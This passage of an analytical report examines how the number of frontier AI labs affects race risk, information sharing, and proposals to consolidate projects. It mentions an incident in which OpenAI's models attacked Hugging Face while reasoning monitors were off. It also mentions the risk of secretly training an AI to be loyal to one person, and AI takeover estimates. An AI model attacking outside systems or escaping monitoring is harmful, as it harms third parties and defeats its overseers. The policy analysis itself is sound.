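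The model has only two firms. With six, a lab has more rivals to learn from, which makes waiting more attractive, but also more rivals that could win customers before it does. Labs could learn from each other without deploying anything if they pooled their test results. If all their AI systems had the same flaw, and each lab's tests had an independent 75 percent chance of catching it, at least one of two labs would catch it 94 percent of the time, and at least one of six almost always would. Real tests are less independent, but a lab would still learn something from five other sets of results.

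### What the labs have exchanged

The main channel between American labs is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says that members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Every member signed, but sharing is voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared details of security flaws, collections of tricks for bypassing safeguards, and improved safety protocols.

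In testimony to Congress in June, the director of the Frontier Model Forum listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs are not on the list, so if a flaw affects every frontier model, some of the labs that most need to fix it might not learn of it. In May, the Forum called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that its members still withhold some information (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

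OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025 by testing each other's public models for safety problems (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic published a result that favoured its rival, which suggests the exercise was more than publicity. But both labs tested models that were already on sale, so neither revealed much about its progress.

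Three labs have also worked together to keep their knowledge from spreading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that they exchange information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train on their models' answers. A copier that one lab blocks can turn to another, and has more places to try when there are more labs at the frontier, so each lab's defences are more useful if the others have good ones too.

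How much labs publish about a finding depends partly on how dangerous it is, as two cases from cryptography show. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two new attacks found with its Mythos model, neither of which affected systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two labs had separately found more serious weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. The statement doesn't mention the labs sharing their findings with each other.

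A finding like this warns defenders but also helps attackers, so telling the government before the public was sensible. But secrecy gives defenders less time when there are more competitors. If each rival has an independent 25 percent chance of making the same discovery within a year, the chance that at least one does is 25 percent with one rival and 76 percent with five.

The table compares these exchanges with the widest one of 2026, an open letter on cyber defence that Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

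| Exchange | Who took part | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement, from March 2025 | all members of the Forum | flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Mutual tests, summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | safety results on public models |
| Action against copying, April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | signs of attempted copying |
| Open letter, August 2026 | more than 100 companies | a public warning about cyberattacks |
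| Cryptography statement, December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | a public warning, with details only for the government |

The largest group shared only a general warning, while the closest look at a competitor's models involved two labs. None of these exchanges was meant to help a rival build a stronger model. Five cases are too few to show that the number of labs explains the pattern, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic took part in all of them and may be more willing to share than other labs.

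An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that labs might share more safety research through private channels, because managers worry less about telling other labs than about telling the public. A larger group would find it harder to keep that research private. If each lab that receives a secret has an independent 10 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 10 percent with one recipient and 41 percent with five. A lab might therefore tell one trusted rival something it wouldn't tell the whole Forum.

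## Should the number of projects be reduced on purpose?

Governments and labs could ease several problems of a crowded race by deliberately reducing the number of projects. Regulators could approve mergers, governments could combine the work into one national or international project, or a lab that was behind could stop competing and help the leader. Each option would also leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology.

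### What a smaller field gains and loses

In most of the models described so far, labs with fewer rivals are slower or more careful, and a smaller field has fewer places where an accident could start. Evaluators could also inspect each lab more thoroughly. METR has six staff inside Anthropic. The same arrangement at six labs would take 36 people with rare skills, and if there were only two labs, 18 of those people could work at each.

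But a smaller field has fewer outsiders who can find a lab's mistakes, and the OpenAI breach of July 2026 shows how badly internal checks can fail. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's promises to regulators, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test on June 27 but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running during the tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and found out only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

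Hugging Face isn't a frontier project, so it could have raised the alarm even if OpenAI had been the only frontier lab. The case supports outside scrutiny more than it supports having many labs. A rival lab can add a model strong enough to test another lab's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025.

A smaller field may also try fewer approaches to safety, which makes it less likely that at least one lab produces an aligned model, as Veld argued. A merged lab could keep all the original research teams, but its managers would probably have to choose one approach for their main model before they knew which was right.

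### One Western project

The most detailed analysis is Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), in which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider merging all Western AGI development into one project. At the end of 2026, such a merger would leave two projects under the response test, if the Chinese labs are counted as one rival. Much of the theory describes this kind of two-project race.

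Hadshar and Davidson expect centralising to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project could still compete with each other. Separate companies might also race less if the government regulated them well, and they have some reasons to compete on safety, such as looking more responsible than a rival. The benefit of centralising is therefore large only if regulation fails and competition mostly makes labs careless.

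Pooling American compute could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. A longer lead would give the pooled project more time to slow down later, but China might respond by pooling its own compute. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Suppose five equal American labs are 12 months from AGI and four equal Chinese labs are 18 months away. If only the Americans pooled their compute perfectly, they would need about 5 months, and their lead would grow from 6 months to almost 13. If China did the same, it would need 9 months, and the American lead would instead fall from 6 months to less than 4.

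Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less innovative, which would make pooling less efficient in practice. Pooling might also provoke China to obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, politicians would find it harder to pause, even with a long lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the dangers publicly.

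On information security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to do it. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it could face stronger and earlier attacks. Some weak points, such as the number of employees, grow with a project's size, not with the number of projects. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, which would probably stop weaker thieves. They are less sure it would stop China, which has the most skill and would have even more reason to try.

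### The objection about power

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project mainly because it could concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training an AI to be loyal to one person. It would have no commercial need to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. These conditions could make it easier for a small group to seize power permanently.

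A government could write rules against this, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because a government can change its own rules, whereas a company has to respond to competitors to survive. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) makes the related argument that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI would lose its independence in a single national project, so it has an interest in making that argument.

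Having several labs limits each lab's power more clearly than it limits the government's power over them. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and by the end of the month OpenAI had signed a deal with the Department of War (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). The government could punish one lab because it had another to turn to. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, cites the dispute as evidence that no stable balance exists between AI firms and the state. A single project might have been able to refuse if it were private, but not if the state ran it, because it would have had no separate management.

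### How firm is the verdict?

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralising into one project is "probably net bad". They are more confident that nobody should be very sure it would be good. They also think how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to take over by itself. Suppose that centralising development in a single project would cut that risk by a quarter but add five percentage points to the risk that a small group seizes power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of AI takeover starts at 8 percent, centralising removes only 2 points and does more harm than good. If it starts at 75 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's worked example, centralising removes almost 19 points and is worth it. Hadshar and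 Davidson put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and they doubt that centralising would reduce it much.

They also assumed that a government could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of racing among Western labs. That assumption looks less safe after 2026, when the White House produced a voluntary accord with no penalties. But a government that can't regulate five labs well might not run one well either, and Forethought notes that both arrangements need a competent government to go well.

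Some arrangements fall between the two. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give private companies access to models close to its best. Or several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second option keeps the number of projects the same and removes much of the reason to race.

### Fewer firms with more resources

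There is also an economic argument for consolidation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in their model, a merger moves some of the firms' resources from speed back to safety, but they claim only that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments".

Below the model's critical number of labs, extra resources make AGI safer rather than riskier. A government that merged labs until they were below that number and then rationed their chips could therefore lose some of the safety it had gained. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain, so they have "room to pursue both safety and new capability".

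The advice is hard to follow because nobody knows the critical number for real AI labs. If it is two, a government that cut the number of labs from six to four and then gave them more chips would make doom more likely. Extra resources also bring AGI sooner in every case, so governments have less time to prepare even when the resources make AGI safer.

The same researchers find that a publicly supported project that puts safety before speed could make private rivals more cautious. Adding a competitor usually makes their race riskier, so the project has to change what the others stand to lose. The earlier invented example, where the winner's prize is worth 100 and every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, can show one way this could work. The table adds a public project with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

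| Chance of doom if a private firm is first | Value if this firm is first | Value if a private rival is first | Value if the public project is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | −30 | −7.5 |
| 50% | −25 | −75 | −7.5 |

At a 20 percent chance of doom, a firm loses 80 by coming second to a private rival but only 57.5 by coming second to the public project, so it has less reason to hurry. At 50 percent, the firm would rather see the public project win than win itself. If the project also shared its benefits, the effect would be stronger.

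A public project would change this only if it had a chance of finishing first and did not give up its caution to stay in contention. It would need enough chips to keep up while using a large share of them for safety, which would be very expensive. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea, but no Swiss project is near the frontier at the end of 2026.

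It is also unclear whether rivals would respond to caution with caution. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they do when a firm's commitment is convincing. But in Gan's baseline, when one of four or more labs slows down a little, the others speed up slightly. A cautious public entrant may therefore work better in a small field than in a crowded one.

### Mergers, a state project or an international one

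A commercial merger wouldn't need a new law or treaty, though antitrust authorities might block it. It would end the rivalry only between the companies that merged, and others could keep racing. It also might not make the merged company more willing to wait. In the earlier examples based on the model by Choi and colleagues, a merged firm would have waited where two rivals with identical technologies rushed. But where both rivals waited to learn from each other, the merged firm would have released at least one technology, because it would have kept the whole benefit of what it learned from the release.

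A state-led project could remove all domestic competition at once. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the leaders of such a project in the United States keep open the option of not building AGI quickly, in case they can't do it safely. They would need procedures for an emergency pause and a plan for negotiating with adversaries. This safeguard is sensible, but to use it, officials would have to abandon a project whose purpose is to build AGI first.

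Nationalisation is already a political issue. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman argues that oligarchs shouldn't control what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer replies to such proposals in general that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. Ackerman's plan would transfer power from the companies' owners to a single government.

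Of these options, only an international project could end the race between countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses such a project as a way to end a treaty that restricts AI development. The members would build AI together, decide how much of the work should go to safety, and impose new limits if needed. The restrictions on everyone outside the project would stay in place.

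A joint international project would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and once finished it could be powerful compared with any one member. The treaty's terms could also give one country a great deal of influence. For example, if the restrictions couldn't end until China joined the project, China could keep them in force by staying out.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

One lab has promised to reduce the number of projects by dropping out itself. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

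It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) doesn't mention it, and says only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts". Desmarais took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But in August 2026 the Charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise.

OpenAI also made commitments to two states about the Charter when it restructured in October 2025. It agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that its for-profit company would publish the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists using those principles among the commitments Delaware secured. The California agreement requires notice before the company changes its formal mission, but not before OpenAI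 edits the Charter.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to describe how it had prepared to keep it. The promise therefore seems to be formally in place, but relying on it would be unwise. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and several labs could pass the two-year test at the same time. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies ultimately put their finances ahead of their missions when the two conflict. Helping a competitor to finish first would be an extreme case of such a conflict.

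Even if OpenAI kept the promise, that would end the race only if there were just two projects. With six, the leader would still have four rivals, none of which has made the same promise.

### From six to five, or from three to two

The table uses the earlier models to estimate the effect of losing one project. The first three rows use the versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model that assume different levels of information, and the next two use Gan's baseline.

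| Measure | Six to five | Three to two |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, nobody knows any capability | 67% to 60% | 33% to 0% |
| Risk, each team knows only its own | 76% to 72% | 63% to 56% |
| Risk, all capabilities public | 86% to 83% | 75% to 67% |
| Length of takeoff period, months | 14.6 to 14.6 | 18.0 to 27.7 |
| Risk of catastrophe | 81% to 81% | 75% to 53% |
| Discount factor needed for restraint, if a cheat takes everything | 0.83 to 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.50 |
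| Chance of an accident, 10% per project | 47% to 41% | 27% to 19% |

Going from three projects to two matters more in every row, though only slightly more in the last. The exception is the earlier case in which ability matters a lot (µ = 4) and teams know only their own capability. There, going from six teams to five lowers the risk from 6.4 to 4.0 percent, but going from three to two raises it from 3.1 to 4.7 percent.

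In Gan's model, labs race at full speed whether there are four, five or six of them, so a field of six would not slow down until the third merger. Each merger would concentrate power further, even the first two. A government that stopped before the third could end up with the drawbacks of consolidation and few of its benefits, apart from a smaller chance of independent accidents.

### Who merges with whom

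These comparisons all remove a project and leave the others equal, which describes a closure better than a merger. A merged lab keeps the compute and staff of both companies, so it may be much stronger than either was. If two of three equal labs merge, the merged lab has two-thirds of the compute and the other has one-third.

When followers merge, they can close the gap to the leader. Suppose the leader needs 12 more months to reach AGI and two equal followers need 17 each. By Gan's rule for compute, pooling their compute would make the followers' research about 1.4 times as fast, so the merged lab would also need about 12 months. The number of projects would fall from three to two, but the leader would lose its five-month lead.

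The next table shows how mergers affect safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5. Project A starts with a capability of 1.0, B with 0.7 and C with 0.6. The capabilities after each merger are invented.

| Merger | Capability of merged project | Lead over second place | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.30 | 40% |
| A and B | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0% |
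| A and C | 1.15 | 0.45 | 10% |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90% |

The merger of B and C more than doubles the risk. It would lower the risk only if the merged project's capability were above 1.3, so that it led A by more than A had led B. NeuroMorph and Elaris consider this kind of merger in Veld's scenario. In reality, a merger of Meta and SpaceXAI might also raise the risk by adding another lab level with the top three.

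A merger between the two leading projects would widen the leader's margin over the next competitor, at least for a while. Based on scores from October 2026, merging Anthropic and OpenAI would have raised that margin from one point to eight, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace. But within three weeks Google had a model that ranked above all of OpenAI's, so the extra margin might have disappeared quickly.

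OpenAI's promise would also produce the safer kind of merger in this model, because a follower would join the leader. But the power objection applies most strongly to this kind of merger, since the merged lab would have the best models, the most compute and no close rival able to check its work. Outside inspection would therefore matter more after the merger.
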